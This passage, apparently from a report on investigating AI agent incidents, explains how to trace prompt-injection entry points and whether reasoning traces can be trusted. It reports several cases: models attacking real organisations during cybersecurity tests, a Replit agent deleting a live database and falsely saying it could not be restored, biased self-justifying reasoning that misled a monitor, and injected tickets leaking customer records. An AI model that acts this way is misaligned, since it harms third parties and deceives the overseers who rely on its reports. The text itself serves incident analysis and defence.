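At each step k, the state sₖ is the model's full context when it decides. The model samples the action aₖ from its distribution over possible actions in that state, and the tool returns the observation oₖ. The investigator supplies a rule that scores each run with an outcome y between 0 and 1. For example, the shop could score a run 1 if the agent emailed one customer's record to somebody else, and 0 otherwise.

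This is a structural causal model, which means that each variable comes from a definite mechanism acting on earlier variables. An investigator can change one variable, leave the mechanisms alone and see what follows. The software offers five changes:

- have the same model decide again at step k, which Shah calls resampling
- force the agent to take a particular action
- replace the result that a tool returned
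- edit the agent's history
- switch to a different model from step k onward

The last option could show how a more resistant model would have handled this ticket.

The software measures a step's responsibility by resampling. It keeps the recorded actions before step k and reruns the model from that step to the end. After many reruns, it compares the share of harmful outcomes with the recorded run and calculates a confidence interval for the difference. With the invented probabilities from the start of this section, the shop would get these results.

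| Step redrawn | Leak rate afterwards | Effect of redrawing | Rise in leak probability at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the ticket | 5% | 95 points | 0 points |
| Looking up forty customers | 5% | 95 points | 85 points |
| Emailing the records | 90% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Apologising and closing the ticket | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |

Reading the ticket seems to matter as much as the lookup, even though the agent reads the ticket in every run. This is because resampling an early step also resamples every later one. When the agent starts again from the ticket, it usually doesn't repeat the lookup, and the effect of skipping the lookup is attributed to reading the ticket.

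Shah ignores effect sizes and picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. He calls this the point of commitment, the last step at which a new decision could still have saved the run.

For the same agent, the step the rule picks can depend on how many reruns the engineers do. If they redraw the email 20 times and see 18 leaks, a 95% bootstrap interval for the effect includes zero, so the rule picks the lookup. If they redraw it 200 times and see 180 leaks, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 percentage points, and the rule picks the email. The engineers should therefore report the size of every effect, or decide in advance how small an effect they will ignore.

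The last column of the table avoids this difficulty by subtracting the next step's effect from each step's own. Shen and colleagues use the same measure for successes instead of leaks. The lookup ranks first on this measure however many reruns the engineers do, unless there are so few that chance hides the difference.

### When harm needs two bad steps

Redrawing one step at a time gives misleading totals when two steps cause harm only in combination. In one of Shah's examples, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong again with probability 0.3 when the model redraws it. The probability of harm then depends on which steps keep their recorded, bad actions:

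- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the model redraws both
- 0.3 if it redraws either one
- 1 if it redraws neither

Shapley values, which also helped to divide responsibility among passages of text, average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could return to their recorded actions. If a step returns first, it raises the probability of harm from 0.09 to 0.3. If it returns second, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1. Its share is therefore

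½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

The two shares add up to 0.91, which is the difference between the recorded run and one in which the model redraws both steps. If an investigator redraws each step alone and holds the other at its bad action, each has an effect of 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, which is more than the total harm to explain. Causal Agent Replay lets the run continue after each redraw, so redrawing the first step also redraws the second. The effects are then 0.91 and 0.7, which add up to an even larger total of 1.61.

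The shares describe how far each step contributed to the harm, not what fraction of leaks correcting that step would prevent. Harm needs both steps to go wrong, so a control that always made either step go right would prevent all of the leaks, even if that step's share was only 0.455. A company choosing a repair may care more about which step is easier to control.

The calculation also sometimes redraws an early step while holding a later one at its recorded action, which can create odd situations. At the shop, the agent might look up no one and then email forty records it never had. The number of possible step orders also grows quickly, reaching more than 3.6 million for ten steps, so the software samples step orders at random until it reaches a set limit.

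Shah tested the method only on small artificial models whose true causes he had chosen himself. In the two-step example, the software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter. In another, it correctly picked the middle of three steps. These results don't show how the method would perform on an agent with dozens of steps and a real model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that Shah doesn't report how often a replayed run matches the original, a figure their replay certificate is meant to provide.

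*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) replaces a step with a better one instead of sampling it again. For each step in a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on tasks such as arithmetic, programming and medical research. However, it executed the corrected runs only for the programming tasks. It predicted the outcome for the other tasks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs.

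CausalFlow finds ways to fix a run, which may not reveal much about a leak. The shop's agent could have avoided the leak by refusing either to look up the customers or to send the email, so CausalFlow would give both steps the full score. Shah's method estimates what this agent would probably have done if it had decided again, which is closer to what an investigator wants to know.

### From the log to the line of code

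Besides the decision the agent got wrong, developers may need to find where the hostile content entered their program, especially if the agent draws on hundreds of stored documents. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) defines the compromise entry point as the function call that first introduced the malicious content to the application, and identifies it by the call's name, file and line number. Their tool for finding it, Origin, was released in November 2026.

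Their main example involves GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that researches a question and writes a report. A user complains that one report contains false information. The trajectory log lists the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model. From these, an analyst rules out the web pages and model hallucination as sources of the false information, and concludes that somebody has tampered with the user's document collection.

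The log doesn't show which line of code read the bad document, because it records the agent's actions but not the function calls that carried them out. The source code contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside data. The analyst can match phrases in the log to the code that printed them and discard calls on paths that the run can't have taken, but that leaves 1,518. Function names help little, since a function called "load" might read a web page in one place and a stored file in another. Checking every candidate by hand would take hours.

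Origin reduces this work as follows:

1. It follows the data that each of these calls returns through the program and records every variable that the data can reach.
2. Developers label the functions that deal with external sources, such as users and web pages, or internal ones, such as stored documents and the agent's memory. In the five applications that Cai and colleagues studied, between 2.4% and 8.9% of functions needed a label.
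3. A set of rules uses the labels to sort functions by their role, such as receiving requests, planning and acting, recalling stored information, or assembling prompts.
4. The analyst asks a question about those roles. For the false report, the question is whether recalled information can flow into a prompt, and from that prompt into an action. Origin returns only the parts of the program that lie on such a path.
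5. The analyst picks a likely start and end from the result, and a second query returns the routes between them that the program could really take. The call at the start of the right route is the entry point.

Cai and colleagues applied Origin to eight incidents in the five applications. Origin found every entry point, with only one candidate left each time. The first query reduced the material to inspect to 6–36% of the original. They also tried three existing code-analysis tools on an easier task, giving them the correct entry point and asking only for the path from there to the harm. The tools failed in 23 of 24 attempts.

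The entry point may lie outside the run that caused the damage, as in one incident involving Quivr, a conversational assistant. An attacker sent Quivr a chat message, which it saved in its memory and later retrieved during another user's conversation. The analyst traced each conversation separately and noticed that both paths used the same table of saved chats. The entry point was the call that had received the attacker's message, but an investigator who looked only at the second conversation would have blamed the memory.

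These results are good, but the sample is small. The rules that sort functions by role misclassify some of them, with precision and recall between 0.70 and 0.88, and an analyst who knew the application less well might pick the wrong start or end. Cai and colleagues recruited four people to test the labelling but none to test the investigations.

### Agents that choose their own next action

Origin's main limit is that it covers only applications whose source code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, such as OpenClaw, the agent that the rogue Cline release installed. Such an agent's source code doesn't determine which tool the model will call, so analyzing the code can't show which tool brought in the hostile text. Origin did succeed with one application that contains a loop in which the model chooses the next action, but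 only because the entry point and the harmful effect both lay outside the loop.

Cai and colleagues say that most existing applications run their steps in a fixed order. The furniture shop's agent does not, but the shop hardly needs Origin, because only one of the agent's tools reads text from strangers and the trajectory log shows when the agent used it. A coding agent that reads web pages, project files and command output has many more entry points, so its developers would have to log individual function calls before an incident.

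### Which repair each finding supports

These methods answer different questions, so they justify different corrections.

| Finding | Repair it supports | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| The step that raised the leak probability most | A limit or an approval just before that step | Allow lookups for one customer per ticket |
| A later step at which a new decision sometimes prevents the leak | A further check at that step | Check the address before sending |
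| A corrected action that would have avoided the leak | A training example or a test for future versions | Test that the agent passes odd tickets to staff |
| The entry point, with the call's inputs in the log | Removal of the hostile item | Delete the ticket and look for others like it |
| The entry point, without the call's inputs in the log | A new log entry just before the call | Record each ticket's number and text as the agent reads it |

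The fourth repair helps whoever maintains the data. In the GPT-Researcher case, the user could delete the one poisoned file instead of distrusting a collection of hundreds of files. The fifth repair would let the developers identify the poisoned file in a future incident, but it does not help with the one that has already happened.

The step that determined the outcome isn't always the best place for a control. Even if the lookup made the shop's leak almost certain, the address check would still have stopped this email. A limit on lookups would also protect customers by keeping other people's records out of the context, where a later injection might get the agent to send them through another channel.

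## Whether the agent's own explanation is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the furniture shop's log includes this text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, its engineers may form a view of why the agent looked up forty customers without hundreds of reruns. Suppose the trace contains this passage just before the lookup:

> The ticket includes a request for other recent customers' records for a delivery audit. This looks like it came from the operations team, so I'll collect the records.

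The agent's reasoning trace suggests that it mistook a stranger's paragraph for a legitimate instruction. The trace is the most direct record of this error, since the tool calls alone would not rule out that the agent recognised the attack and complied anyway. The model also writes the trace before it acts, so the trace can influence the action, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at their employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, relies heavily on traces. They call analysing the model's reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident at all, but say it is unclear how to verify what the model wrote.

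### What traces leave out

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) and wrote plausible explanations that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Biases of this kind, including a user suggesting an answer, cut accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks.

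Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

A model can follow a hint in a quiz without writing anything down, but it would probably struggle to carry out a long plan in an agent's run without mentioning it. The AISI team still found gaps in long traces when they recreated the Mythos 5 attack in simulation. Depending on the model, the written reasoning included consideration of harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs where the attack went ahead. In the other runs, an investigator can't tell whether the model never considered the harm or considered it without writing it down. For the same reason, a trace that never mentioned the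 hostile ticket would not prove that the ticket was harmless.

### Anthropic's first diagnosis

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 provide the most thorough test of how far investigators can trust a model's words. Three of them are the break-ins that McKerchar discussed, and none was a prompt injection. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations in which they had to find hidden data in a fictional setting. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them.

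In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, the company described the first three:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into another company's system, then stopped after recognising that the company was real.

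Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise, and it inferred this belief from what the models had written. But it also said that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. AISI was more cautious about its own incident. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers were not yet sure in August when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

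By August 31, Anthropic was blaming the models' conduct as well as its own operations, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September it published a full assessment and withdrew its earlier reliance on the traces, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The faults it now named were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

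### Testing a stated reason

An agent's stated reason for an action implies how it would have acted under other conditions. If Mythos 5 continued because it believed the internet was a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested such predictions by editing the transcript shortly before a decision and resampling from that point.

| Model | Reason in the trace | What Anthropic changed | Result |
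|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It continued because the internet was simulated | Added signs that it was real | Acted outside the test about 45% of the time, as before |
| Opus 4.7 | It continued because the real company was part of the exercise | Added a record showing a long-established business | Engaged the company's system in 67% of runs, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | The same | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged the system in 23% of runs, almost always only to read |
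| Research model | It stopped because the company was real | Replaced the company's name with a fictitious one | Never stopped, against 5.5% before |

The test results were consistent with Opus 4.7's explanation that the company was real but part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, but a notice denying permission did.

Mythos 5's explanation was a poor predictor of its behavior. Signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead as often as before. Its belief still had some effect. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This fits a model that would continue if it had almost any excuse to do so.

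The reasoning in a trace can also affect what the model does next. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the environment was real into the research model's reasoning, the model stopped every time, but it never stopped when given a statement that the environment was simulated. These experiments are limited because an edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and each resampled run starts after the model has already made questionable choices.

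The furniture shop could test its trace this way. If the agent wrote that the request seemed to come from the operations team, the engineers could label the ticket as a submission from the public form and resample the lookup. If the agent still looked up the forty customers as often as before, its stated reason would be a plausible but poor explanation of the leak.

### What Mythos 5 answered when questioned

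Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs that the systems were real, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why it dismissed them.

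The investigators then paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% over the next couple of hundred actions and was close to zero by the time it published the package. Investigators who asked at only one point could have reached very different conclusions about what the model knew, depending on which point they chose.

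The question's wording also affected how often Mythos 5 admitted possible harm. It did so in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When Anthropic asked why the model was continuing despite a possible risk, in 56% of cases it switched to claiming certainty that nothing was real, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back.

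For its third method, Anthropic examined activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. One tool translates them into written descriptions. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 came with a description suggesting that the environment was real. In a separate analysis, 4% of the model's answers denying harm showed a stable sign of rationalisation. But the tool's descriptions can be made up, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise an answer that does justify continuing. Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own. The revised diagnosis rests mainly on resampling and the contradictions between the model's answers.

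The assessment also includes results from a simulated exercise, which was not a replay of the incident. Anthropic designed the exercise so that its only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the model's reasoning treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. Both were in fact simulated, so the 82% figure can't show how often the model would do the same to real people.

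### Confessions

After an incident, people often ask the agent what happened, and it may apologize. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

An agent's apology or explanation is just more generated text. If the shop's engineers open a new conversation and ask the agent why it sent the records, the model has only the log they give it, and it will write an explanation that fits. Opus 4.7's answers changed readily when Anthropic questioned it. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system,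 the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. But when Anthropic replayed key moments of the run, the model's reasoning included doubts about its authority in only 1.5% of reruns. The concession shows what the model could work out when prompted, but it is little evidence of what the model had considered during the attack.

A model can confess to something it didn't do. Anthropic inserted questions into incident transcripts that other models had produced, and had Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 answer them. Both admitted to biased reasoning nearly every time. Anthropic finds such candour reassuring, but the result means that a model can admit to bias without remembering the decision.

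A confession can still give investigators things to check. In one answer, Opus 4.7 mentioned an action that had probably deleted a real user's account. Investigators could look for that deletion in the company's records without trusting the rest of the answer.

An agent's promises about its future conduct are no more reliable than its explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues edited a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work to include more and more evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after 16 edits it still attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. An agent that assures the furniture shop it would never email a stranger's records may therefore email them on the next ticket.

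### How reasoning can mislead a reader

An agent's written reasoning can persuade its readers, including other models. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its monitors, a Claude-based system that reviews finished runs. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm. Investigators should therefore read the actions first without the reasoning, then with it.

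This also matters for Anthropic's search for other incidents. Its July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs but missed a set that had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It is encouraging that the search found the Mythos 5 incident, since the other monitor had accepted that model's misleading reasoning, but a search that depends on a model's judgement can't rule out further cases.

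METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It had apparently published no findings on them by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was a lighter review based only on Anthropic's risk report. METR finished a separate investigation at OpenAI in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined there were spoofed. Investigators therefore need to confirm that a trace is genuine before weighing its contents.

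### Two diagnoses of the same incidents

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Main failure | The test environment and the way people ran it | The models' biased reasoning and recklessness, which the environment's failure exposed |
| Mythos 5's statements that the internet was simulated | A false belief | A conclusion biased towards continuing |
| The research model's decision to stop | A hopeful sign about newer models | Possibly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays |
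| Main corrections | Better containment, monitoring and instructions | Those measures, plus new alignment tests and training |

Outside readers disagree about whether the September diagnosis replaces the July one. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* treats the September diagnosis as contradicting July's. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still blames the evaluation supply chain, because all four incidents happened in environments from the same partner.

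The two diagnoses describe different links in the causal chain that made the harm possible. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, however the models reasoned. A different model might also have prevented the one involving Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise treats the model's conduct as an aspect of the institute's own incident, alongside the security of its tests.

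The partner's faulty environments explain how the models got internet access better than they explain what the models did with it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

The July and September diagnoses conflict over how the misconfiguration led to the attacks. In July, Anthropic held that the misconfiguration had created a false but arguably reasonable belief, and that this belief explained the attacks. The later experiments count heavily against this for Mythos 5, because evidence that changed what the model wrote usually didn't change what it did. If the July account were right, accurate information about the environment would be almost enough to fix the problem, but on the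 September account a company also has to change the model.

Anthropic then examined the model's training, including a decision that Mythos 5's explanations of its own reasons could not have revealed. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible exercises and rewarded it for accepting failure. It released a version without those exercises, partly because staff found it more usable and partly because weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias, but it is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

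## Who investigates, and what they must disclose

Anthropic could test and then withdraw its first diagnosis because it had the transcripts, the models and the training records. After most leaks, no single party has all three. The furniture shop rents its model, its customers were harmed, and a researcher who later finds the same weakness may know only that a certain kind of ticket exploits it.

| Party | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
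|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The exact model version, training and change records, and any reasoning it hides from customers | The shop's tool settings, and often any sign that a leak happened |
| Deployer (the shop) | The tickets, the prompts its scaffolding built, the tool calls and the permissions | The model's internals and hidden reasoning |
| Person harmed | The scam call and its date | Any record of how the data got out |
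| Outside researcher | A working exploit and the responses it produced | Filter logs, design documents and evidence of real victims |

People who run an agent on their own computers may also hold evidence, such as which accounts they connected to it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer these details. They also note that someone who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. The shop's customer can't provide such information because she never used the agent.

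The party with the best records of an incident may have no reason to look at them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared Anthropic's July disclosure with OpenAI's disclosure of an attack by its own agent on the AI company Hugging Face. In both cases, the company whose agent caused the harm held the main record and examined it only after something else prompted it to. Some victims in the Anthropic case learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. Hugging Face had apparently noticed an intrusion, since it had already contacted the FBI, but OpenAI took about a week to connect the activity to its own test.

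### What the public record of EchoLeak leaves open

EchoLeak is one of the best-documented attacks on an agent, but as Ezell and colleagues found, public information can't fully explain it.

| Open question | Why public accounts don't settle it | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the filters fail? | Their design and limits are not public | Filter logs and system documentation |
| Which other emails would have worked? | Nobody has published a systematic test | Tests on the version of Copilot in use at the time |
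| Did the model mistake the email for a user's request, or recognise it as malicious and comply? | Either would produce the same leak | Reasoning traces and resampling |
| Does the fix stop more than this one attack? | Microsoft's advisory doesn't describe it | The change log for the fix |

The last question matters most to customers, who have to decide whether to keep using the product.

Without this evidence, even the type of failure is open to dispute. Microsoft classed EchoLeak as a filtering mistake. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, lists it under prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, and data and model poisoning. The third label seems wrong, since the guide defines poisoning as contaminating a model's training data, and no account of EchoLeak describes that.

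### How much to publish

People who favour full publication argue that other companies run similar agents and can't learn from reports they never see. Ezell and colleagues add that outsiders can't check a company's analysis or hold it accountable if its reports stay internal, and that developers have little incentive to share unflattering findings. Publication can also force a company to act. Cline removed its vulnerable agent within 30 minutes of Khan's public post, after more than five weeks of private reports had achieved nothing.

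Others want to limit publication so that it doesn't help attackers or expose victims again. OWASP advises companies to remove architectural details and internal prompts from their documentation while still containing an attack, and to share findings later without identifying anyone. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also recommends removing personal information and reporting flaws to the AI provider. It acknowledges that the extra work of anonymising data discourages companies from sharing anything.

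A third option is to give independent investigators confidential access. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers let them work on site or use special interfaces to the model, with technical support. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents is an example of outside access. Confidential access protects secrets, but the public has to trust a conclusion it can't check. Ezell and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse such evidence. They suggest publishing part of the data, or regular reports on trends, to keep private investigations accountable.

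These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different information. Other companies need to know which controls failed. They gain much less from the exact attack text, since an attacker can reword it. An independent investigator does need the text, along with the logs. The shop could therefore publish something like this:

> A ticket submitted through our public form caused our support agent to email forty customers' records to an outside address. The agent could look up any customer and email any address, and we have removed both abilities. We have contacted everyone affected. We have given the ticket's text to the model's developer and will show it to independent investigators, but we are not publishing it.

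### Stopping the agent without destroying evidence

An agent left running may leak more data, but stopping it carelessly can destroy evidence that isn't in any log, such as its current context or its notes from earlier runs. Published guidance covers both dangers but is inconsistent about which to deal with first.

OWASP's guide broadly follows an older sequence from NIST, the US standards agency: prepare, detect and analyse, contain the attack, remove its cause, recover, and review. For a direct attack on an AI system, it puts log collection in the analysis stage, before containment. For an attack through a supplier's component, it calls for "immediate" containment, which can include removing the software container the model runs in. It mentions preserving forensic evidence only under post-incident activity, when much of it may be gone.

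The Coalition for Secure AI says teams should make forensic copies before containment. But for systems with memory, its containment steps include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, and a hurried team could easily do that before copying anything. Its sample playbook for prompt injection has a similar problem. When the hostile text arrives in a retrieved document, the playbook's steps are to filter or remove the content, alert the security team, and then record the full incident. If software carried out those steps automatically, investigators might never see the text that caused the incident. The coalition's playbook for attacks on an agent's memory is better because it calls for isolating the session and sending analysts a snapshot before anyone deletes anything.

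According to the coalition's summary, NIST's current guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3, replaces the old linear sequence with six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This gives companies flexibility, but the guide doesn't settle what an engineer facing a live leak should do first.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from agencies in five countries, doesn't prescribe an order either, but several of its recommendations reduce the conflict. It recommends software that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly. It also advises operators to deny agents write access to logs and require human approval to delete them. For investigations, it recommends CAST to find "underlying root causes at the system level", although CAST's teaching materials warn against looking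 for a root cause.

Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, suggest preparing several degrees of containment for each system, so that a team can revoke one connection in minutes without shutting down the whole service. For the furniture shop, a sensible order would be:

1. Block the agent's outgoing email at the mail server, which closes the channel without altering the agent.
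2. Pause the agent so that it starts no new tickets.
3. Copy the logs, context, memory and tool settings to storage that the agent can't change.
4. Remove the hostile ticket, clear any affected memory and restrict the tools.
5. Test the new limits before restarting the agent.

If the shop can't block the email separately, it should shut the agent down at once, because leaking another forty records would be worse than losing some evidence.

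### Who leads the investigation

The coalition's example division of duties makes the AI engineers both responsible and accountable for the technical investigation, and the legal and compliance team accountable for what the company tells outsiders. The engineers know the system best, but they may also have chosen the permissions that caused the leak. A company that follows this division should at least have somebody from another team review the engineers' findings, as Google does with its postmortems.

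The shop will also need help from its model's developer. OWASP advises customers of a compromised provider to demand a root cause analysis and a timeline for fixes. A provider may ignore a small customer's demand unless the contract requires it to respond, so OWASP also recommends checking contracts for audit rights and duties to report breaches. Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking whether a supplier must also report an incident that begins in its own systems and spreads to the customer's.

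If investigators use a language model to read the logs, it may refuse to analyse the hostile text. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend arranging access beforehand to an alternative, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment.

### What the law requires

The legal duties most likely to cover the shop's leak come from privacy law and would be the same if a clerk had sent the email. Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, Article 33 gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to them is high, as the scam call suggests, Article 34 requires the company to tell them without undue delay. The company must tell the regulator what happened, roughly how many people the breach affected, the likely consequences and how it is responding. It can supply these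 details in stages and doesn't have to explain why the agent obeyed the ticket.

Every US state has its own breach law, as the Coalition for Secure AI notes. Since January 2026, California has generally given companies 30 days to notify residents. But its law covers only particular kinds of data, such as a name combined with a Social Security or bank account number, so a leak of names, addresses and furniture orders might not be covered.

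The laws written for AI put more emphasis on causes or on severe harm, but they mostly bind other companies.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Would it cover the shop's leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days at most for a serious incident, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No, because ordinary customer support is not a listed high-risk use |
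| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Doubtful, and the duty would fall on the model's developer |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so a leak could count, but it is unclear whether a leak of forty records would be serious enough. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a much narrower set of events, such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone.

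The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a postmortem. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which asks for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them. The final code, published in July 2025, kept the root-cause requirement. Ezell and colleagues noted that, at the time of the draft, the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to use. Without that guidance, a developer could claim to have complied by reporting only that the model followed the wrong instruction.

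Article 73 also restricts repairs that could destroy evidence. A provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The shop has no such duty, but it would do well to adopt the rule.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, and extending the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours, so companies need to check which dates apply to them. Meghnagi and colleagues add that operators of essential services and financial firms may have further duties under two other EU laws, NIS2 and DORA. They advise companies to work out which rules cover each AI system before an incident occurs.

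### What incident databases record

These reports might not become public, so researchers who want to compare incidents often rely on databases that civil society groups and the OECD maintain. According to Ezell and colleagues, the databases contain only public or voluntarily submitted information, much of it from news articles. If a leak at a small shop never made the news, it would probably be missing from them.

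The AI Incident Database's entry on Cline, for example, has a short description, a date, the companies and products allegedly involved, and links to five reports, two of them Cline's own responses. It lists Cline both as the company that deployed the agent and as one of the parties harmed. It has no trajectory log, prompts, reasoning traces or tool settings. The date is February 17, when the rogue release appeared, although the hostile issue that Bargury found dates from January 28.

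The entry also lists suggested similar incidents, chosen by comparing text. For Cline, these were a copyright dispute over GitHub Copilot, biased pictures from the image generator DALL-E Mini, and climate misinformation on YouTube. None of them involves prompt injection or stolen credentials, and readers are asked on the site to flag unrelated suggestions.

Some databases also classify technical causes, but only as precisely as public information allows. Ezell and colleagues cite a Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups. The database listed the cause as "distributional bias", but the public record didn't show what had produced that bias, such as the instructions given to human raters. They also cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A broad classification might put both in the same category,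 although engineers would need to fix different things.

The databases cover many developers, which no company's internal records can, so they are useful for finding cases and seeing which kinds of harm attract attention. They can't show how often agents leak data or which control fails most often. The shop could make its entry more useful by submitting its list of failed controls, which wouldn't reveal its customers' data or the attacker's text.
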